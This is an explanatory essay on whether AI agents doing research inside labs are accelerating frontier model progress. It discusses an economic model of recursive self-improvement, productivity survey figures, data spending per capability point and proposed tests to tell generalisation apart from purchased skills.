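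AI agents are doing much more work at OpenAI, but so far this has not made frontier models improve much faster. Between May and October, agent work per researcher rose elevenfold, to the equivalent of 5.7 working days for every calendar day. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The full effect may not be visible yet, because work on a model begins months before its release. Progress may also be limited by bottlenecks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) mentions bottlenecks such as computing power and tasks that are hard to automate. If agents did four-fifths of the research instantly, the remaining fifth would still limit the speed-up to a factor of five.

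### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. In their model, this happens if

R × S × G > 1.

R is the return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. G is the effect of better algorithms on capability. They put it at about 6.5, so a one-point gain on the Epoch index takes roughly 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency. S is the effect of capability on research. Given those values of R and G, S has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

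Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and his colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the return per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

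Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that the wider economy needs. Agents might become very good at optimising code and benchmark scores but contribute little to models that learn efficiently in new environments. In that case, AI research would speed up, but people would keep the jobs full of unfamiliar problems. But they describe how the plan could succeed by accident. A narrow system optimising only for a benchmark score might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that lets models keep learning after release.

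### Signs that would tell the views apart

A useful measure would be how much developers spend on expert data per unit of capability gained. If a company spent $1 billion in a year and its models gained 15 points on the index, each point would cost $67 million. If the next 15 points cost $2 billion, that would suggest the company was still buying skills one at a time. A falling cost per point would suggest that earlier training was helping models learn later skills.

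Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and suggest building partial ones from suppliers' accounts. So far, those accounts fit the first reading better. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times its half-yearly average in 2025, while the index rose steadily. But Mercor may have taken business from its competitors, and later points on the index may be harder to gain.

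Success in fields for which developers have bought no data would be more direct evidence. Researchers could pair fields of similar difficulty, where developers bought data for only one of the two, and test successive models on both. If scores rose from 40 to 70 per cent in the fields with purchased data and from 40 to 45 per cent in the others, most of the progress would have come from the purchases. If the other fields reached 65 per cent, the models would be generalising well. Only the developers know exactly what they bought or generated, so they would have to publish a list or show one to an outside auditor.

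Another sign is the gap between a model's performance on benchmarks and in paid work. A model trained heavily on tasks that resemble the tests should do much better on the tests than in a job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting this automation.

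The gap looks enormous in the wider economy. Cunningham and his colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But even an excellent general learner would have little effect on firms that hadn't reorganised their work around it.

Researchers could test whether slow adoption or poor learning explains the models' small effect on firms by giving models and people the same paid jobs and having clients judge the results without knowing who did them. If the models matched people on routine jobs but fell well behind when the client changed the procedure halfway through, that would support the view that developers are buying skills one at a time. If the models matched people in both cases, slow adoption would explain most of the small effect.
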